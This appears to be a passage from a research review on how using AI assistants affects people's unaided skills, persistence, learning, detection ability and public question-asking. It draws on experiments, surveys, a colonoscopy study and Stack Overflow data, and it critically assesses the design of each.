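The first experiment has the largest gap and is the least trustworthy. The researchers wanted to analyze only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 AI users. If all 49 had stayed in and solved the final problems at a rate of two in 12, the highest possible score for someone excluded for poor performance,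 the gap would have been about 0.03 instead of 0.17. The difference in skipping could also have shrunk, since people who can't do fractions probably skip a lot.

Liu and colleagues fixed the flaw in their second experiment. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded those who solved none. Including people who failed the attention check, this removed similar shares of both groups (11.7% of AI users and 12.9% of controls). The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that the group had already seen, then removed it for the final problems so that both groups lost something. The gap fell to 0.06, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is roughly one more unsolved problem for every six people.

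This is the best of the three estimates, though one difference between the groups remained. The instructions encouraged the controls, but not the AI users, to use pen and paper and take their time. Controls who already had a pen out would have had an advantage with fractions.

Because the researchers counted skipped problems as wrong, some of the gap in solving between AI users and controls comes from people who didn't try. If AI users had attempted as many problems as the controls and solved all the extra ones, the gap would have narrowed by about half in each experiment. The rest comes from wrong answers, so lower motivation isn't the whole explanation.

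Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower persistence. One is that people who get answers in seconds come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone starts to feel harder. Each request for an answer could then make the next unaided attempt less appealing and another request more likely. Monosov similarly suggests that many easy answers might make people less tolerant of effort. The other explanation is that people find out what they can do by struggling with problems and sometimes succeeding. Someone who has copied 11 answers has had little chance to learn that she could have found them herself.

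Both are plausible, but the experiments did not test them. A simpler possibility is that losing a helpful assistant is much more annoying than losing a sidebar one has already read. People could also skip without losing money, because their pay did not depend on how well they did.

The researchers acknowledge that people used the AI in sessions of only about 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The researchers also note that their assistant gave complete answers on demand, and that one that asked questions instead might have done less harm. A newer model would probably not change the result much, since this assistant already had every answer.

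### Learning something new

Most adults learned fractions long ago, but people also use AI to do things they have never learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

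The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. The difference is large, about 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few people the true effect could be much smaller. The AI users weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI assistants to programmers, and Shen did the work in an Anthropic program, so any commercial bias would probably have favored AI.

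Shen and Tamkin also found that some participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, a problem that could affect many online experiments. In their first pilot study, 35% did so, and in the second, about 25% did despite explicit warnings. They switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu's group only asked people not to use other tools, and secret use by either group of participants could have made the gap between them look larger or smaller than it was.

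Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more with AI. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it, while supervisors watched for forbidden AI use. On an unaided test right afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, again without AI, they scored 3.9 points higher and wrote better essays than the others.

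The instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn, and based part of their pay on how well they did. The students in the AI group spent about as long on the assignment as the others, but they spent more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing. People can use the same assistant to understand something or just to finish a task, depending on their goal.

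### Answers, hints and explanations

If so, what people ask the AI for should matter. At the end of their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant. The table compares their results on the final problems with the control group's.

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
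| None | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Control group | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

People who took answers did worst, and those who asked for hints did about as well as the controls. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions or more conscientious, which could explain the difference. The researchers point out that the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but they also warn that the way people used the AI may not have caused the difference.

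The people who ignored the AI practiced alone, just as the controls did, yet they solved 89% of the final problems compared with the controls' 77%. That gap is a good reason to take that warning seriously. Most likely, people who turn down answers from an AI differ from average in ways that don't show in their work on three easy fraction problems. The people who wanted hints could differ in similar ways from the people who wanted answers.

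Shen and Tamkin found a comparable pattern when they watched the recordings of their AI users and sorted them into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
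| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people in the top three rows learned about as much as those without AI, or more. Those who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code did worst, even though they asked it many questions, so the number of questions people ask is a poor guide to how much they learn. But these groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach. Contractor and Reyes likewise found that students who had the AI explain things kept their gains, while the 9% of AI users who had it do the writing did not.

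*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes experiments that randomly assign access to AI from ways of using it that researchers only observe. To learn whether hints are better than answers, researchers have to randomly assign people to get one or the other.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested what people could do after AI help was removed, in two experiments with 1,100 people. In one, 460 people thought of creative uses for three everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe, with two minutes for each. Some saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, some saw seven general strategies for coming up with uses, and the rest had no help. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone thought of uses for a new object alone. In the other experiment, 640 people looked for a word that goes with three others, such as "book"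 for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Some received GPT-4o's answer, and others received words associated with each of the three and encouragement to find the connection themselves. Everyone then did two more puzzles alone.

In both experiments, guidance had worse aftereffects than answers. People who had seen strategies came up with less original ideas for the new object than the controls, who had worked alone, and their ideas were more alike. People who had seen ready-made uses did not differ significantly from the controls. In the word puzzles, people who had received guidance later solved 10.6 percentage points fewer than the controls (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6), while those who had received answers did not differ significantly from the controls.

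This is roughly the opposite of what Liu's results for hint users would suggest. One possible reason is that Liu's participants asked for hints when they wanted them, whereas Kumar and colleagues showed everyone in a group the same kind of guidance five seconds into each task. People who get hints they didn't ask for may spend their time reading instead of thinking. The guidance was also longer than the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have left people more tired by the end.

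A third randomized comparison also gives little support to the idea that less help is better. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development in Logical Reasoning* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated assistant that never made mistakes, then alone again. For a small deduction from their score, one group could ask the assistant for the positions of three objects, and another for the position of only one.

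People with the more informative assistant did better on the puzzles while they had it, and afterwards they did not differ significantly from those who had never had help. People with the less informative assistant did no better while they had it and somewhat worse afterwards. Wu and colleagues call this decline significant, but its p-value of 0.08 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. They suggest that the less informative assistant interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzles much easier, especially when it repeated what a clue already said.

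They also report that people who used the assistant on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people who never used it. The researchers matched the two groups on their scores from the first eight minutes, but the heavy users may still have asked for more help because they were learning more slowly. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), another study with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI later got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

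The case for hints over answers is therefore weaker than it first appears. Hints look better in studies where people chose them, but not in those where Kumar's and Wu's groups assigned them. An exception is Bastani and colleagues' comparison of two AI tutors for high-school students, in which the tutor designed to give hints did less harm than the one that gave answers.

### Noticing that something is wrong

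Most of these tests measure whether people can solve a problem or remember a subject, but two come closer to problem finding. One is the debugging part of Shen and Tamkin's quiz, which tested finding what is wrong with a piece of code. The gap between AI users and the others was larger there than on questions about concepts or reading code. Practice is a natural explanation, since the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical AI user only one. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and people asked about a bug usually know there is one to find.

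The other test concerns fake news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) held three sessions over four weeks with 67 people. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the truth, and judged new items without the chatbot.

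Discussing items with the chatbot raised people's accuracy on those items by about 21 percentage points, but they did not get better at judging new ones. At the start of the last session, before they talked to the chatbot that day, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet 18 of the 67 people doubted at first that the chatbot was teaching them anything but said at the end that it had.

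Rani and colleagues also report that people's accuracy on new items, judged right after talking to the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items that people took to be real. The researchers suggest that people had come to rely on the chatbot and become less vigilant, but they acknowledge that they had no comparison group without AI. Such a group might have declined too, out of boredom or because the later items were harder. The experiment is decent evidence that being talked out of false beliefs doesn't teach people to spot new fake items, but only weak evidence that it makes them worse at it.

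### From solving problems to finding them

No published experiment appears to have had people practice with or without an AI and then come up with questions or frames for a new problem on their own. The closest is by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, along with several sources of information. Participants had to write a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution, and some had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Afterwards, everyone had to state the root cause of the problem and answer questions about what they had read, without the assistant.

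The people who had used AI did no worse on this follow-up. Among people with less education, those who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Stating a root cause is a form of framing, so this counts against the fear that people who get a diagnosis from an AI end up with no understanding of their own. But the question about the root cause concerned the problem they had just worked on, so they could repeat the AI's diagnosis from memory. The follow-up also combined this question with tests of memory, so someone could do well on it and still be unable to diagnose a new problem.

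Everything else has to be inferred from tasks that the experimenters set. Persistence is the most promising link between those tasks and problem finding. Finding a problem often means continuing to look when nothing seems wrong, or talking to a building's tenants even with a list of elevator motors already available. People will probably do less of this if AI help makes them less willing to make an effort. But skipping an assigned fraction problem in a paid study is very different from dropping a question one cares about, and Liquin's experiments suggest that people can be just as curious about an answer that takes more work.

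The evidence on the second link, knowledge, is mixed. Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less about Trio with AI, so they would presumably notice fewer oddities in a Trio program. Students in Contractor and Reyes's study learned more with AI, so they might ask better questions about gene editing.

The creativity results are weaker evidence about problem finding than they seem, because the two are only loosely related, with an average correlation of 0.22. Even if that correlation existed entirely because originality helps people find problems, a drop in originality of 0.3 standard deviations from AI help would lower problem finding by only about 0.07 standard deviations, too little for any of these experiments to detect.

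How people are paid may matter more than any of these links. Two studies that paid people the same regardless of performance found harm (Liu and colleagues; Shen and Tamkin), while two that paid for good performance found none on average (Contractor and Reyes; Cruces and colleagues). The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, problem finding may be more vulnerable than skills that schools and employers reward, because people are seldom paid for noticing a problem that nobody asked them to look for.

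A direct test would be feasible but large. Researchers would need around 800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the one in Liu's second experiment. They would also need judges to rate the frames. If those ratings were only as reliable as the pooled ratings of the art students' drawings, the study would need nearly 1,200 participants.

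## What surveys and longer studies of regular use show

Most people who rely on an AI assistant have used it for far longer than the 15 minutes Liu's participants had. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects they measured could erode people's abilities if those effects accumulate with daily use. Whether they accumulate depends on how much of each day's effect remains the next day. Suppose one session lowers someone's performance by 0.2 standard deviations, as in Liu's second experiment, and a fraction k of the total reduction carries over to the following day. After many days, the reduction right after a session settles at 0.2 ÷ (1 − k). That is 0.2 if nothing carries over, 0.4 if half does, and 2.0, a severe loss, if nine-tenths does. No study appears to have measured k.

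Researchers have surveyed regular users or followed people for months or years. These studies capture much more realistic use than a short experiment can, but most make it hard to tell what caused what.

### Students who use AI more report reflecting less

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities in the spring of 2025. The students rated statements about their coursework habits from 1 to 5. The statements covered reflection (checking one's own understanding and noticing gaps in it), need for understanding (wanting to know why a method works), and critical thinking (considering alternatives and questioning evidence). Reflection is the closest of these to problem finding, because it includes noticing that something doesn't make sense.

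Students whose reported routine use of AI was one standard deviation above average tended to score 0.66 standard deviations below average in reflection, 0.41 below in critical thinking, and 0.21 below in need for understanding. Students who trusted AI more also used it more, as did those who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk or felt confident with computers. The links between use and thinking habits did not differ significantly between students with more and less experience of AI.

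A few printed figures are inconsistent. The interval for need for understanding runs from 0.09 to 0.34, but the estimate is −0.21, and the interval for trust's indirect effect on reflection doesn't contain the estimate. These are probably reporting errors, since median scores on all three habits fell steadily from the quarter of students who used AI least to the quarter who used it most.

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) reports a similar link among 666 people in the United Kingdom. People who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores, and the youngest participants, aged 17 to 25, used AI more and scored lower than older ones. But the paper gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. Gerlich recruited participants through social media, and nearly half had doctorates, so the sample poorly represents the public. The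 questionnaire had 23 questions, and some of those on critical thinking asked people to rate themselves.

Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another. The new table covers how often people do activities that require deep thinking, but its education figures are still identical to those in the table of critical-thinking scores. Two different measures would almost never produce identical figures. Until someone explains this, Gerlich's survey adds little to Choudhuri's.

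### Which came first

Correlations like these could arise even if AI had no effect on how people think, because people who dislike puzzling over things may be more likely to use it heavily. In a hypothetical group of 200 students, 100 are reflective by temperament and 100 are not. If 30 of the reflective students and 70 of the others became heavy AI users, and none of them changed as a result, a survey would find that 70% of heavy users were unreflective, compared with 30% of light users. The correlation between heavy use and reflectiveness would be −0.40, almost the same as Choudhuri's coefficient for critical thinking.

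A third factor, such as workload, could also produce the link. A student with a job and five courses has less time to reflect and more reason to use AI. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't establish causes, but they suggest a "cognitive debt cycle" in which AI use weakens students' habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. Their data fit this cycle and the workload explanation equally well.

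To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure the same students repeatedly and see whether a rise in AI use comes before a fall in reflection. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a step in this direction, a two-wave survey of knowledge workers by Subramanya and colleagues. Heavier AI use was associated with greater dependence on AI, and greater dependence was associated with a feeling that one's skills were fading. But the survey did not test whether those skills had faded.

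Self-reports of AI use can also be misleading. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who had clearly used AI denied it. Students who want to look good may both understate their AI use and overstate how much they reflect. If some students do this and others answer frankly, the two answers will be negatively correlated even if AI use and reflection are unrelated.

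### What workers mean by less effort

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week for three examples of that use. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 usable examples. They also rated whether AI had changed the effort required for six kinds of thinking. They reported less effort in 72% of the examples that involved analysis, which includes breaking down a problem, and in 55% of those that involved evaluation, which includes checking quality.

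Lee and colleagues point out that less effort could mean people do the same thinking with better support, hand some of it to the AI, or think less. People may also be confusing the effort of thinking critically with the effort of the whole task. For example, someone whose assistant types up her analysis of the tenants' complaints has saved effort without framing the problem any less carefully.

Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with 30% higher odds. People who were one standard deviation more inclined to reflect on their work in general had 68% higher odds. This last result supports the idea that people bring their existing habits to AI, although participants reported both the habit and the critical thinking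 in the same survey.

Participants' descriptions of critical thinking mostly concerned the AI's output. Of the 319 participants, 125 described checking the output against objective criteria, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. Only 30 described writing or revising prompts, and 6 described clarifying their goals before using the AI. These counts are weak evidence that thinking has shifted from framing problems to checking answers. The researchers had introduced critical thinking with examples such as checking the tone of an email and the accuracy of code, which may have led people to think of checks. Participants also didn't describe the same work without AI, and people may seldom mention their goals in any survey about work.

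### A question about framing

Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, describes an online questionnaire with an item on how often people facing a complex problem turn to AI "before I have spent meaningful time framing the problem myself". The answers range from "almost never" to "almost always".

If the building owner answers "often", she thinks she turns to AI early. Asking thousands of people the same question every year could show whether more people think they do this. That would be useful evidence about displacement, but it would not show that people's frames had become worse or that they could no longer frame problems alone.

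The item is an imperfect measure even of displacement. Alam points out that someone who deliberately brings in AI early as a scaffold will seem to be offloading. The owner might ask an assistant to question her about the tenants and do more framing than she would have alone. "Meaningful time" may also mean two minutes to one person and an afternoon to another, and people may not notice that they have stopped framing problems.

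Alam presents PAUSE as an aid to self-reflection and has not validated it. PAUSE keeps all answers in the user's browser, so it produces no data on how common the habit is. To get this data, researchers could ask the question and record how long people work on a problem before sending their first prompt.

### Essays over four months

The best-known study to follow AI users over time is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025). *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes the design. Fifty-four adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).

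The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less closely linked. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the first session, 83% of this group could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Neither result shows a loss of ability. People struggle to quote sentences they didn't write, and a brain may be less active because a tool is doing some of the work.

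The final session came closer to testing for a loss. Eighteen people returned and switched conditions, so nine former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and nine people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided in earlier sessions, and Kosmyna and colleagues called this accumulated disadvantage "cognitive debt".

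Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, writing in The Conversation in 2025, offered a simpler explanation. The people who had always written unaided had already done so three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the study. A fairer comparison would give both groups equal practice. In a published comment on the paper, Stankovic and colleagues also criticized its small sample, its EEG analysis and inconsistencies in its reporting. The crucial group in the final session had only nine people, so the session is best treated as a reason to run a larger study.

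*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) provides stronger evidence of a lasting difference, though in knowledge rather than thinking. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Among the 85 who took it, the ChatGPT users averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%. According to Choudhuri and colleagues, Barcaui attributes the difference to skipping useful difficulties, such as taking notes and testing oneself. The ChatGPT users had probably learned less to begin with, so the result doesn't show that they lost a skill. It also conflicts with Contractor and Reyes's finding that students who had used AI were still slightly ahead after a week.

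### Ten years of math problems

Rismanchian's group studied far more people over a much longer period, using records from ALEKS, an online math-learning platform. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and manipulating a graph on the screen. If students were using AI to skip work, they should have become faster at word problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but not at graph problems.

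In 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025, the time college students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 2.8% per quarter over eleven quarters, or 27% in total. It fell by 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. On a separate placement test, students also sped up on word problems when they were unsupervised, but not when someone was watching.

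The researchers then looked at whether students knew less. On supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% interval 2% to 44%). If 60% of students used to get a problem right, about 53% would after such a drop. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

The two changes could have separate causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use predicts both. The rise in scores on unsupervised tests is good evidence that students used AI during those tests, but it doesn't establish why scores fell on supervised ones. If students had become weaker readers after the pandemic, for example, they would do worse on word problems than on graphs whether or not they had practiced with AI. The researchers checked for different trends before ChatGPT and found none, but their data on supervised results began only in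 mid-2020. They also could not observe AI use directly or link a student's practice to her later test.

AI is still the most likely explanation for the drop in study time, and a plausible one for the drop in knowledge. Solving word problems is somewhat closer to framing a problem than doing plain arithmetic is, because students have to work out which calculation to use from a description, but the textbook still supplies the problem.

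### Doctors looking for polyps

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the study most relevant to noticing problems. It examined four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera, and the AI marks possible polyps on the video. The researchers compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

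Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A student given a fraction problem is told what to solve, but a doctor examining a bowel doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to keep looking carefully when everything seems normal. The same is true of the building owner before any tenant complains. Detection is narrower than problem finding, since the doctor knows what kind of thing she is looking for, but both depend on noticing something that nobody has pointed out. If the AI usually points it out first, doctors may gradually search less carefully.

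The study was observational, though, and had no comparison clinics that went without AI over the same months. Including those done with AI, the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of later patients, a smaller share than they had found without it earlier. That could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors were searching less thoroughly, since the AI can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but only a randomized study could rule out the other differences, for example one that introduced AI at different clinics in a random order.

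*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which productivity rose early on but expertise gradually eroded.

### Studies that point the other way

Long-term use of technology isn't always associated with cognitive decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts two bodies of research on older tools. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. But Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. People whose memory is failing often stop using their computers, so reverse causation could make technology look beneficial here, just as it could make AI look harmful in Choudhuri's survey.

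Teaching can also make a difference. Alam cites a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues in which students handed routine parts of writing to an AI and concentrated on analysis and revision. Their critical thinking improved more than it did for students taught in other ways. So regular use may strengthen some skills if it frees time to practice them, but an assistant that also did the analysis would not free time for that practice.

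### Duration, recovery and who is most affected

In March 2026, *The Cognitive Divergence* reported that no study had tracked the same people's attention or writing ability over several years of AI use. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still described irreversible decline as a hypothesis. Barcaui's test suggests that gaps in knowledge can last at least six weeks, but people can fill them by studying. It is unknown whether reduced persistence or vigilance lasts that long.

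Recovery has received even less attention. None of these studies retested regular users after a few months without AI. The Polish clinics would be a good place to try this, because they already record what doctors find. If detection rates recovered within weeks of switching the AI off, doctors would need only occasional practice without it. A slow recovery, or none, would be much more worrying.

The studies offer some evidence about who uses AI most, but those people may not be the ones it affects most. Fifth graders probably showed no change on ALEKS because few of them used chatbots unsupervised. A ten-year-old who used one as much as a college student does might be harmed more, since she is still learning the basics. Choudhuri's confident, technology-loving students reported less reflection largely because they used AI more. To learn who is most vulnerable, researchers would have to give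 different kinds of people the same access to AI and follow them long enough for any differences in their unaided abilities to appear.

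## Questions asked in public and problems chosen in science

AI can improve each person's chance of framing a problem correctly while lowering the chance that anyone in a group does. In an invented example, ten building owners get complaints about slow elevators. There are ten plausible ways to frame the problem, and the same one is right in every building. If each owner picks a frame independently and at random, each has a 10% chance of being right, and the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they all instead take the same frame from an AI assistant that is right 20% of the time, each owner's chance doubles, but the chance that at least one is right falls to 20%.

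This matters only if the owners talk to one another. If they don't, the assistant helps, because on average two owners in ten will have the right frame with it and only one without it. If an owner who finds the right frame tells the others, the group is better off with ten different guesses. An experiment that scored each owner separately would show only the improvement.

### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

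Programmers have asked each other questions on Stack Overflow since 2008. Anyone can post a question, strangers answer it and vote on the answers, and everyone can read the result.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) is the best-known study of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow. It compared weekly posts, counting both questions and answers, with posts on four similar sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum, chosen because ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics.

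In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 posts a week to 40,000. Relative to four comparison sites, the decline averaged 15% over the period and reached about 25% by the end. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too. Their comparison rules out causes that affected all five sites equally, but not causes specific to Stack Overflow.

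The estimates for questions alone are a little less certain. An earlier version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated an average fall of 12%, which was not quite statistically significant. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* found an average fall of 14%, and the fall had grown to 28% by May 2023.

These early estimates now look small. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these monthly counts from the site's public database.

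| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The numbers depend on when someone runs the query. For June 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported 1,076 questions and KIberblick later found 1,705. The database also leaves out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions, so the fall probably looks smaller than it was.

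The number of questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, which many programmers blame on moderators who closed questions quickly and a harsh tone toward beginners. But that decline took more than eight years, and the number fell by a further 99% in the next four. Some of the later fall may have been self-reinforcing, since people have less reason to post on a site when its experts are leaving. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

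### Which questions disappeared

Easy questions about popular subjects were the first to decline. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python into three levels of difficulty, after checking the model against human ratings. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Rare topics also gained share, and the topics that already had the most questions lost share.

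Han and colleagues conclude that more complex knowledge persists, but the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share grows, because the total is shrinking. If the whole site had the same mix of basic and advanced questions as Python, it would have received roughly 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and 2,200 in December 2025. Basic questions would have fallen from about 37,000 to fewer than 300.

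Studies disagree about whether the remaining questions are better. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little change in the votes that posts received, and similar declines among new and expert users, so they argue that ChatGPT displaced good posts as well as bad ones. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports a substantial rise in average quality. It attributes this partly to the disappearance of simpler and weaker questions, and partly to people using the time ChatGPT saved them to write better ones. Votes are an imprecise measure of quality, because users may judge each post against the others they see that week.

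The most encouraging result for problem finding comes from Neha Sharma and Simin Li. They found that Stack Overflow posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% in the months after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. People who no longer had to ask routine questions may have gone on to ask more unusual ones. The rise can't have lasted on Stack Overflow, though, because it amounted to roughly 1,700 questions, more than the whole site received in September 2026.

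### Fewer public questions, but perhaps not fewer questions

Stack Overflow's question counts can't show whether people wonder less. A programmer who used to post one question a month and now asks a chatbot twenty disappears from the counts, and so does one who stops asking because she no longer cares how her code works.

Other evidence suggests that most of the questions moved to ChatGPT. Posts declined most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, which ChatGPT handled best because its training data included so many examples of them. A general loss of interest in asking questions would probably not have reduced posts most where ChatGPT was strongest. Del Rio-Chanona told INET Oxford that people were asking ChatGPT about these languages instead.

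Programmers describe the same change. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) covers more than 30,000 people. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a company statement that 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions. The company adds that developers report asking more advanced questions and checking AI answers on the site. The company has an interest in saying so, and the number of advanced questions has probably fallen too.

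Some questions may also never have occurred to anyone. An AI agent that writes and runs a program can fix its own errors before the programmer notices them. This saves her time but gives her fewer occasions to wonder why something failed.

In some places online, people still ask strangers for help. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for facts or advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities, on subjects such as knitting. Between the six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, with a 95% interval from a 3.4% fall to a 14% rise. By 2024–25, when far more people used AI, the relative rise was 24%, though Google had by then changed how it sent readers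 to Reddit. AI-written posts don't seem to account for the result, because their share had grown by only about 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. The comparison often produced differences as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT, because different kinds of communities were already growing or shrinking at different rates. For example, posts in communities where people ask questions for fun, such as Explain Like I'm Five, fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at about that rate for at least five years. This is a good reason to doubt modest estimates of ChatGPT's effect, including the first ones for Stack Overflow. Drift of that size can't plausibly explain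 a 99% fall in four years.

The difference between the sites may be partly because people visit Reddit for company as well as answers. Burtch, Lee and Chen found no decline in Reddit's programming communities either, and suggest that social ties protected them (Boston University, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, 2025). Stack Overflow offered mostly answers, which a chatbot can supply.

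### What private answers leave behind

When someone asks a question in public, others can use the answer for years. Patrick Cornelißen points out in KIberblick that a programmer with the same problem two years later would find the answer, objections to it, and perhaps a warning that it no longer worked in the newest version. A solution from a private chat helps one person, and others can't see it. Five members of a team may ask an AI the same question and get five slightly different answers.

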